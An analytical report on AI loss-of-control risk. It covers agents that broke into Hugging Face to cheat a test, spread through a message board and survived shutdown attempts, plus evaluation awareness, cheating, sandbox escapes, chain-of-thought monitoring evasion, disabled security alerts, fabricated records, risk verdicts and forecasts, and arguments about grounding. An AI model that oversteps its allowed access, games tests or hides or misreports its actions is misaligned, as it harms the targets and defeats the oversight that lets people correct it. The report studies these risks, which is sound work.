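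On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier, an agent whose working memory had been reset wrote programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI thinks the cause may be training meant to make models resist prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If so, training meant to make the model safer produced a new kind of misbehaviour.

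It is difficult to say whether such events are becoming more common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of them, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a peak of 10.5 in March. This 8% increase could easily come from wider use of agents or greater attention after the news about Hugging Face.

### Has anyone lost control?

Stuart Russell thinks present models can act on their own against their developers' instructions. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and that OpenAI lost a large part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents. So far these events have been confined to computer networks, but he thinks they could easily occur in financial markets.

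The United Nations' scientific panel was more guarded in its September brief on the incident. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says the incident combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that made this possible.

The facts support him on each point. The agents' goal was to obtain a pass by deception, which OpenAI had not asked for. They were capable enough to break into a real company. The environment gave them a shared server, an indirect route to the internet and several days without effective supervision. But the conditions don't specify how severe the problem must be. A misaligned goal can be petty or monstrous, and an environment can allow an agent to misbehave for a weekend or permanently. An incident can therefore meet all three conditions without being a catastrophe.

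According to the United Nations, the panel sees two ways to interpret the incident. The obvious one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case better security would help a lot. The more serious one is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals of their own, so that they deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. Better security would help there too, but perhaps only until agents understood the safeguards well enough to plan around them.

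The details of the case support both readings. OpenAI had left a weak point in a server that thousands of agents used, and its staff missed several warnings. OpenAI also found that misbehaviour had increased during training, which poor network security would not explain. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will remain controllable, and that halting one incident does not guarantee that people can halt the next.

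### How far is this from a takeover?

One of the signs Baum wanted people to watch for was models hacking on their own in pursuit of their own goals, and the July incident is the closest case so far. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, and their instructions did not allow the methods they used. Something else would still have to change before a similar event could threaten humanity's future.

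One difference is that the agents' goal was to pass a test that would soon be over. Nothing in their reasoning, as Wijk and colleagues describe it, suggests an ambition beyond that. Narrow goals can still lead to broad behaviour, as in Baum's example of a system that starves people while it maximises production. The agents' harmless goal led to a search for power on a very small scale. Of the 100 agents from the busiest hour, 66 showed a general interest in acquiring login details or access to shared computers, which they had no specific use for but expected to be helpful.

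The agents' strategy was much weaker than their hacking. They divided up work, shared tools and broke through real defences, but their whole campaign was based on a false belief about how OpenAI would score them. Some also supposed that Hugging Face might be running part of their test, though the investigators found no good reason for this. More than a thousand agents worked for days without discovering that they could have just handed in their answers. Hacking gives quick feedback, because a command either works or fails. The agents had no such feedback about the scorer, and feedback about a government's intentions would be even harder to get. This supports claim A, at least for the models in the incident.

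They also had few resources of their own. The agents could run commands on Hugging Face's computers, but the neural network that chose those commands stayed on OpenAI's chips, at OpenAI's expense. To survive a shutdown, a model would need a copy of its weights somewhere else, enough specialised chips to run it, and a way to hide or defend both. To make a takeover permanent, it would have to keep them hidden or defended for years. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. None of the systems involved could have kept a power station running, which RAND's researchers considered necessary for any attempt at extinction.

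METR judged in June that current models were unlikely to cause a catastrophic loss of control, more because of their limited capability than their good behaviour. It also took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI could detect clumsy cheating, METR reasoned, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it might worry more about a model that misbehaved less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. The events of July weaken the case for comfort, because OpenAI took 11 days to notice what had grown out of the message board, even though the agents hid very little from people.

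The remaining difference is resistance to shutdown. The UN panel's first report, published in July, found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw, and that nothing guarantees that agents will follow instructions. The agents at Hugging Face put up much less resistance when the company locked them out. One treated the lockout as a sign that the service was overloaded and planned to wait for it to recover. Another posted on the message board that its login no longer worked.

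Yet OpenAI had difficulty stopping the activity for good. It erased the agents' messages on 6 July, but new agents had built another message board two days later. Keys that some agents had left behind were still available to others on 19 July. The activity could continue without individual agents preserving themselves, because they passed on their notes and tools. OpenAI also had to find everything it wanted to switch off. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of models involved, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

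People had seen signs of trouble long before then. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents did not have to prevent anyone from switching them off, because the people who could have stopped them had seen only parts of the activity and did not understand how serious it was.

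## What do developers, scientific panels and forecasters conclude about present models?

In November 2026, Anthropic rated its newest model's risk of behaving unsafely as low. Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Both could be right, because Anthropic was judging a model it had already built, while Hubinger was forecasting a decade in which companies may build much stronger ones.

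### Verdicts on present models

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes their tests and their own view of the dangers. Much of it concerns misalignment, which means that a model has goals or habits its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's rating of this risk rose from "very low" to "low" during 2026. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new worrying properties compared with Fable 5, a more capable model whose risk Anthropic had rated "very low". By November the rating was "low" for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two ratings are easy to confuse, and in June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of Fable 5's system card, which said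 "low" where the detailed section said "very low".

Anthropic also has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and later decided that version 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

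In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic about CB-2 and tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment. But he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what biology result would have triggered CB-2, and he rejects its decision that the model does not cross the threshold for automating AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

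OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe a model's abilities, not its overall risk. Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

An international group of scientists found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios's summary. The UN's scientific panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, in July 2026. The panel's 40 members wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, but they did not rate individual models.

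| Who judged | Which model | Question | Answer | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Leading models | Can they cause humanity to lose control? | No | Evidence up to December 2025 |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol and other models of the time | Will they cause a catastrophic loss of control? | Unlikely | June 2026 |
| UN panel | AI agents in general | Does science guarantee that they will follow instructions? | No | July 2026 |
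| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | How high is the misalignment risk? | No new concerns compared with Fable 5, rated "very low" | From July 2026 |
| Stuart Russell | Current systems | Do existential fears concern them? | No | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | How high is the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations? | Low | From November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Could they replace the experts needed for a new weapon? | No | From November 2026 |
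| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | How strong are its dangerous abilities? | Critical in hacking; High in biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement | From November 2026 |

None of these questions is exactly claim A. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest, but its evidence predates the Hugging Face break-in and the models that solved AISI's hacking ranges. Russell's remark is more recent but is one person's judgement. According to Axios, AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents at Hugging Face showed some of these abilities on a small scale, but little long-term planning.

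United Nations (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the lack of a guarantee is not a prediction of harm. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never fall, but they can calculate how much weight it will bear. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for an AI agent, so the reassuring verdicts are based on tests and judgement.

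### Forecasts about later models

Forecasts often leave out the period or the exact outcome, which makes them hard to compare. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's figure for "the next decade", which runs until 2036, but the summary gives it for "this decade", which ends in about three years.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind believes there is at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and calls this "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Axios collects other estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes some kind of doomsday. Some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. The safety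 researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%.

In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, respondents estimated how likely it is that further progress in AI will wipe out humanity, or take away its power in a way that is about as drastic and lasting. This is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe. The question had no end date and was about future advances, so a researcher could answer 50% and still think the models of 2023 were harmless.

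Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers gave estimates of this risk. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Even without the lowest and highest 5% of answers, estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

More recently, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts how likely catastrophic harm was between 2025 and 2030 if companies carried on as they do now, according to Axios. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, and the lowest was 12.8%, for false information. Both are higher than the earlier median of 5%, although the period is far shorter. "Catastrophic" presumably meant something much less severe than the end of humanity's future, since few people would expect false information to end it by 2030.

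#### What language models answer

Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at every available reasoning setting. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. In 88% of the answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. They almost never chose malicious use, which Russell considers the higher risk in the next year or two.

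The agreement is not strong evidence that 10% is right, because many of the models learned from similar texts, probably including published surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Their developers also trained them in how to answer sensitive questions. Kauk therefore does not treat the answers as independent judgements, and he warns that AI systems may give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.

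More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. More capable models may understand the danger better, or they may just reproduce expert opinion more accurately. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers stay the same when developers keep published estimates out of the training data. His survey shows the answers people get when they ask a model about the risk, but it doesn't help assess claim A, because the question was about future advances.

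#### Are the numbers worth anything?

Hussein Abbass calls such percentages unscientific. Hinton has given one himself but largely agrees, and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the numbers rest on no special knowledge. Someone who knows how to train a model does not necessarily know how governments will react to it, or whether people will give it control of power stations. The range of answers in the 2023 survey supports this objection, because researchers would not disagree so widely if they had a reliable way to estimate the risk.

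A possible reply is that people have to decide what to do anyway, and a government that refuses to estimate the risk and lets companies continue is still acting as if the risk were small enough. The objection also applies to reassuring guesses, such as Yann LeCun's view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", so it is no reason to replace 10% with zero. The forecasts show that many well-informed people take the possibility seriously, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

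### Unable, unwilling or contained

People argue that AI models are safe in three ways. In an argument from inability, they claim that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In an argument from disposition, they claim that it would not try, and in an argument from safeguards, they claim that people or software would stop it. Similarly, a bank might trust a cashier because he does not know the combination to the vault, because he is honest, or because a camera records him.

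In Baum's formula, P_T is small if a model lacks the necessary abilities, and P_K is small if the model is disposed to be harmless. Safeguards also reduce P_T, but only where people use them.

Inability is the easiest of these to test. If skilled testers try everything they can to make a model complete a dangerous task and it still fails, its goals hardly matter. The main exception is when a model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Disposition is harder to test, because testers can observe a model in only a limited number of situations and have to infer what it would do in all the others.

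The *International AI Safety Report 2026* based its verdict about loss of control on the view that current models lack the abilities it would require, and METR mostly did the same in June. This kind of argument has become much weaker for hacking. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections because GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, so its case for releasing the model depends heavily on safeguards.

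Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and mainly about Mythos 5 and a model it calls "Model 2", combines all three arguments:

- **Inability:** the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or abilities to act without anyone noticing.
- **Disposition:** the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic does not know about, is very unlikely.
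- **Safeguards:** these are likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain situations. If it is unknown and appears everywhere, they are only "somewhat likely" to do so.

Safeguards are thus weakest in the worst case, severe hidden misalignment, so Anthropic has to rely more on such misalignment being very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of severe hidden misalignment and that safeguards would fail in 40% of such cases. The chance of both is 0.8%. If the chance of misalignment were 10%, the chance of both would be 4% with the same safeguards.

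Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that such misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Each reason on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion only if they are fairly independent of one another.

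For example, suppose somebody puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each piece of evidence is half as likely to look this good if the misalignment is real as if it isn't. Four independent pieces reduce the odds to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If all four share the same weakness and so count as one, the odds are 1 to 8, or about 11%. A shared weakness is plausible here, because Anthropic also learned about its earlier models largely through tests, which those models might have recognised.

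A reassuring verdict on Claude or GPT does not apply to every present model, because models from different companies can behave very differently. The startup Gray Swan tested how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon did best in a different test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in text and succeeded against it 2.3% of the time. That test measured resistance to outsiders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it.

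### Do models behave the same way outside tests?

Arguments that models are safe because they are not disposed to cause harm work only if models behave in real use as they do in tests. The UN panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that would favour their continued operation.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether agents respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

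In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. In real use, this happened in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases. All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they wrote more often in the test that they were being evaluated.

The likely reason is that models often misunderstood the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in text. In the second case, they presumably took the warning for a trick and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Mentioning only that there was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct or an incorrect purpose shifted the results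 substantially in opposite directions.

This test made the models look less safe than they were in practice. But the same mechanism could hide a danger, because a model that correctly guesses that a test measures honesty may be honest only during the test. The study covered only six models, and its test cases matched real cases only approximately.

An outside experiment with Claude suggests that tests can also understate how often a model misbehaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

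A simple formula shows how much such a difference could distort a verdict. If a model misbehaves at rate q when it thinks it is in a test and at rate r when it does not, and it thinks so in a share a of cases, then its overall rate is

a × q + (1 − a) × r

If q = 7% and r = 34%, and the model thinks it is in a test in 80% of test cases but only 10% of real ones, testers would measure a rate of 12.4%, while the rate in real use would be 31.3%. The 80% and 10% figures are invented, but they are within or close to the ranges OpenAI found for its own models.

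Anthropic also looks for test awareness inside its models, using tools that read their internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the result for Mythos 5.2: in 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The awareness could make Mythos 5.2 look better or worse than it is, and nobody can correct the other results for it without knowing which.

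This affects how to interpret one of Anthropic's most encouraging findings. The company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment) and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which required breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of these cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A better disposition probably explains at least part of the improvement, because Opus 5.5 did this in 3.3% of cases with almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 may also have recognised the test more often.

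More realistic tests would help, but they go out of date. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, according to Infobae. A model can recognize even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. So OpenAI also monitors how models behave in training and in real use, and gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. These agents found models that used other people's login details, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. In an earlier case inside the company, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them.

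### Can people still follow the reasoning?

Developers also look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, usually with the help of another model. Much of what investigators know about the agents' motives at Hugging Face comes from reading their chains of thought. This method is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the model's behaviour.

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6. GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, and it is more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. In his commentary, thezvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, but he concedes that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts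 at sabotage or escape.

Less readable reasoning also makes evaluation awareness harder to measure. Hsu and Arnesen counted written mentions of being tested, so they would have missed a model that recognised a test without mentioning it. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra already recognises tests without mentioning them. Anthropic's method examines a model's internal activity instead of its writing, but the results are reliable only if the tools interpret that activity correctly.

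### Who judges, and which models?

A developer typically sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has passed. It can also change the thresholds. In its August risk report, Anthropic described updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. An update may make a threshold stricter or clearer, but the company making the change also wants to release the model. The same report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is not an independent check because Anthropic developed Claude.

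Outside organisations do some of the testing. AISI, METR and Frontier Design, for example, tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. But the UN panel calls the institutions needed for independent assessments "embryonic", and most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

Commercial interests can lead a company to understate or overstate the dangers of its models. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to call it safe. Some sceptics quoted by Prothom Alo suspect that companies exaggerate the dangers because frightening technology looks powerful and attracts investors. The Standard reports that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" before its shares went on sale. Companies include many unlikely risks in warnings to investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence of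 what Anthropic expects.

In September, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). This admission is more credible because it could cost the company money.

Readers also learn little from published verdicts about models that only a company's staff can use. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on such a model. In September, OpenAI held back another model that was more powerful than those it had on sale. In its risk report, Anthropic considers a catastrophe through customers' use of its models unlikely compared with one through use inside the company. That makes sense, because an internal agent may have access to research code and large amounts of computing power, and may help train its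 own successor. A model could therefore be most dangerous before the company publishes its system card.

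## Why might text, images and audio not be enough for abstract reasoning?

Claim B is about a method of training, and tests that a particular model fails cannot prove that the method will never work. Anyone who holds claim B therefore needs a general reason to think that recorded text, images and audio leave something out. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such reasons, but most of their arguments were about something other than abstract reasoning, such as meaning, physical skill or human-like intelligence. It therefore matters what each argument would rule out if it were right.

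### Grounding

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more Chinese words, so the learner could keep looking up words forever without finding out that one of them means "horse". Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a machine can mean anything by themselves, and not just to the people who read them.

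Harnad was thinking of older AI systems, which followed rules that programmers had written. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar worry to language models. In their story, two English speakers on neighbouring desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and Bender and Koller thought it would fail as soon as someone asked it something like how to build a coconut catapult.

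If they are right, a model that learns only from text cannot mean anything by its words, and it will fail when a question requires knowledge of the things those words refer to. The prediction of failure has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often give plausible answers to such questions.

They also deny that a language model's words must be meaningless. A system's word for dogs can be connected to other words, to stored facts, to what another speaker means or to pictures of dogs. None of these connections solves the problem that Harnad's dictionary illustrates, because even a picture inside a machine is another representation. The word must be connected to actual dogs. Most philosophers who work on this think that connection requires two things. The representation must carry information about dogs because of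 some causal link, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have acquired a function that it can fail to perform, usually through learning or evolution. Smoke has no such function, so it cannot be mistaken about a fire in the way that a deer can be mistaken about a wolf.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet both conditions. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, yet people can talk about it because they learned about it from others, and a language model trained on people's writing is connected to uranium in the same way. Pretraining may not give the model the right kind of function, since a prediction of the next piece of text is right or wrong only about text. But when human raters reward true answers, the model's output is judged by whether it matches the world.

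This reply concedes something to claim B, because the missing ingredient comes from training by reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that solved examples in a prompt may also supply it. More tentatively, they say pretraining might do so in a narrow domain such as a board game, where the most efficient way to predict the next move is to learn the rules.

They do not think images or sound solve the problem. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. The network would learn far more than a text model does about how things look and move, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world. A real example is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. It connects the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, but they think it was not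 trained to be right about dogs. The difference may not be that sharp, since a camera recorded a real dog, whereas a human rater often judges an answer from memory.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what grounding gains us if it is not evidence of understanding. The question is fair, because a correct plan for breaking into a computer works whether or not the model means anything by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words such as "and" and "or" may get their whole meaning from their relations to other expressions. This seems largely true of "same", "different" and "only once" as well, the only concepts needed for the puzzle with the letters, numbers and notes. The most abstract parts of reasoning may therefore need grounding least.

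### Bodies and new concepts

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, thinks that adding pictures and sound to text will not produce general intelligence. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he says a generally intelligent system must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing the board game Othello, cannot be done with pen and paper, and he doubts that any description in symbols contains everything one needs to know to do it.

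He also doubts that fluent text shows knowledge of the world. People know that "the fridge is in the apple" is wrong because fridges are bigger than apples. A model could instead learn a grammar rule that allows "the apple" before "is in" and "the fridge" after it, but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every pair of objects without ever representing their sizes. Experiments on models' internal workings could test whether they do this.

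Pictures would not necessarily help. Developers often train a model to convert a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. But the same photograph could have the caption "a dog", "Anna's birthday present" or "the reason we need a new sofa", so no single caption is the right match. Spiegel says newer designs are less rigid but still process important details in separate parts of the network, one for each kind of data, which is a bad way to form coherent concepts.

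His argument about new concepts is the most relevant to claim B. People spent hundreds of thousands of years inventing and refining the concepts that now appear in books and pictures. He argues that a model trained on these learns to copy the finished concepts without learning how to make new ones. People can form a lasting concept from a few examples, name it and use it in analogies. If models cannot learn to do this from text, images and audio, they lack something very close to abstract reasoning.

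A lack of physical skill is less of an obstacle to a dangerous system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems couldn't do physical tasks such as untying a knot. Physical skill would matter more if a system had to survive without people, which RAND's researchers thought would be necessary in any attempt to cause human extinction. Even then, one program could make the plans while another controlled the robots' hands.

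The part about concepts is harder to answer, but copying and inventing are not completely separate. Most people also inherit nearly all their concepts. A student can learn what a gene is without repeating the work of the people who discovered genes, and can then apply the concept to a new case. Models can do something similar on a small scale, as when they interpreted the invented phrase "winking at pringles" after seeing one definition. Spiegel accepts that such abilities can be impressive, but says they become more limited as tasks get more complex and less like the training data. This limitation is a difference of degree that benchmarks can measure, and it could shrink.

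His remedy also suggests that the data are only part of the problem. He proposes one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. Developers could build the perception system with existing recordings, and only the action system would need experience of its own. He also predicts failure only "in the near term", which is much weaker than claiming that the method can never work.

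Giving a model a body may not be enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot in which a language model turned requests such as "bring me an apple" into a series of steps. The model's weights did not change when the robot succeeded or failed, so the model learned nothing from having a body. In another experiment, an agent in a simulated room looked at unfamiliar objects, received their names and was rewarded for picking up the right ones. This agent had no physical body, but the rewards for its actions shaped its training.

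If Spiegel is right about concepts, models that learn only from recordings should be poor at leading scientific research and at inventing strategies unlike any in those recordings. They could still commit fraud or exploit known security flaws, because people have already supplied the concepts for both.

### How much data does a child get?

Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information for a machine to learn how the world works. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records one version of his calculation, which compares the text used for the largest language models with what a four-year-old has seen:

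- **Text:** 10^13 pieces × 2 bytes each = 2 × 10^13 bytes
- **Child:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

The child has taken in about 58 times as much data as the text contains, though LeCun gives the figure as 50. Yet a person reading eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to finish the text.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun puts both the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10^14 bytes. The child would receive that amount if each nerve fibre carried one byte per second instead of ten. So the child might be far ahead or about level. Even if they are level, the child needed only four years of ordinary life to take in that much data.

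Bytes may be the wrong unit. By LeCun's method, ten seconds of looking at a blank wall count for as much as ten seconds of watching someone fix a bicycle. Measured in words, the model receives far more data than a child. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. At three-quarters of a word per piece, LeCun's 10^13 pieces of text are 7.5 trillion words, or 125,000 times as many as the child hears. Neither count measures how much a learner can get out of the data. LeCun accepts that video is much more repetitive than text, but says a system needs that repetition to learn by prediction.

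Blind people complicate the argument. A commenter in the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* recommends including blind and deafblind people in any such comparison. Someone blind from birth misses nearly all of those 10^15 bytes and can still become a mathematician. This shows that abstract reasoning does not require an enormous amount of visual data, though text alone may still not be enough, because blind people can also touch things and move around.

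If LeCun's argument is sound, it rules out human-like understanding from text alone, but not learning from video, which he recommends. He objects that current video models are trained to predict every detail and, because many details are unpredictable, produce a blurry average. His alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract description of the scene and ignores the rest, and it could still learn from recordings. LeCun also favours letting machines interact directly with their environment, as Brookings notes, but his argument about the amount of data gives no reason why recorded video would be insufficient, so it is poor support for claim B.

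### Does language supply the abstraction?

The philosopher Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, sees the small size of text as an advantage. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes up nearly as much storage as the whole of *War and Peace*. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. Most of the extra bits describe details like the thief's coat and the colour of the wall. The message leaves these out, so a system predicting what the owner will do next has far fewer possibilities to consider.

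Rothschild and LeCun agree that video is much harder to predict than text. LeCun concludes that developers need a better way to train models on video, while Rothschild concludes that the people who wrote the text had already done much of the abstraction.

His evidence is a comparison between AI systems that learned from language and those that didn't. Language models can draw reasonable conclusions about physics, people's motives, numbers and much else. When he asked GPT-4o what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, it answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. Systems that learned without language can recognise faces or play Go extremely well, but each works in a narrow field. A game-playing program may need hundreds of hours of practice at a video game that a person picks up quickly.

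Rothschild also describes results that would prove him wrong. One would be a system trained without language that continued videos in a way that required good reasoning about causes and people. Another would be a program that learned new games as fast as people do. In a note added in May 2026, he says that newer systems, including models that reason before answering and Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, would not significantly change his argument.

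The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled experiment. Text teaches a model facts as well as language, and Rothschild accepts that the benefit may come from the large amount of information people have written down. Researchers may also not have found the right way to train a model on video yet.

Language may matter less for human reasoning. Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues, who study language and the brain, argue that language is mainly a tool for communication and that no form of thought tested so far requires it. Infants and animals can reason about causes and other minds without words. Rothschild thinks this is compatible with his view, because he claims only that language makes some kinds of reasoning much easier. For example, people can tell two things from three without number words, but they seem to need symbols to grasp exact quantities above three.

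If he is right, a model can get a great deal of abstraction from text alone, and images and audio may be less important than either side assumes. That counts against claim B, but it doesn't address Spiegel's worry about new concepts. A model that gets its abstractions ready-made might reason well about anything people have words for and still be poor at inventing useful new concepts.

### Do small errors add up?

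LeCun has another objection, which applies to any model that writes its output one piece at a time. Suppose each piece has a probability e of being an error that ruins the answer, independently of the others. The chance that n pieces contain no such error is

(1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, the chance of getting every piece right is 37% for 100 pieces but only 0.004% for 1,000. For a 50% chance, e would have to be about 0.07% over 1,000 pieces and about 0.0007% over 100,000. Making e ten times smaller lets a model produce only about ten times as many pieces with the same chance of success. On this view, models will remain unable to produce long proofs and plans, however much text or video they learn from.

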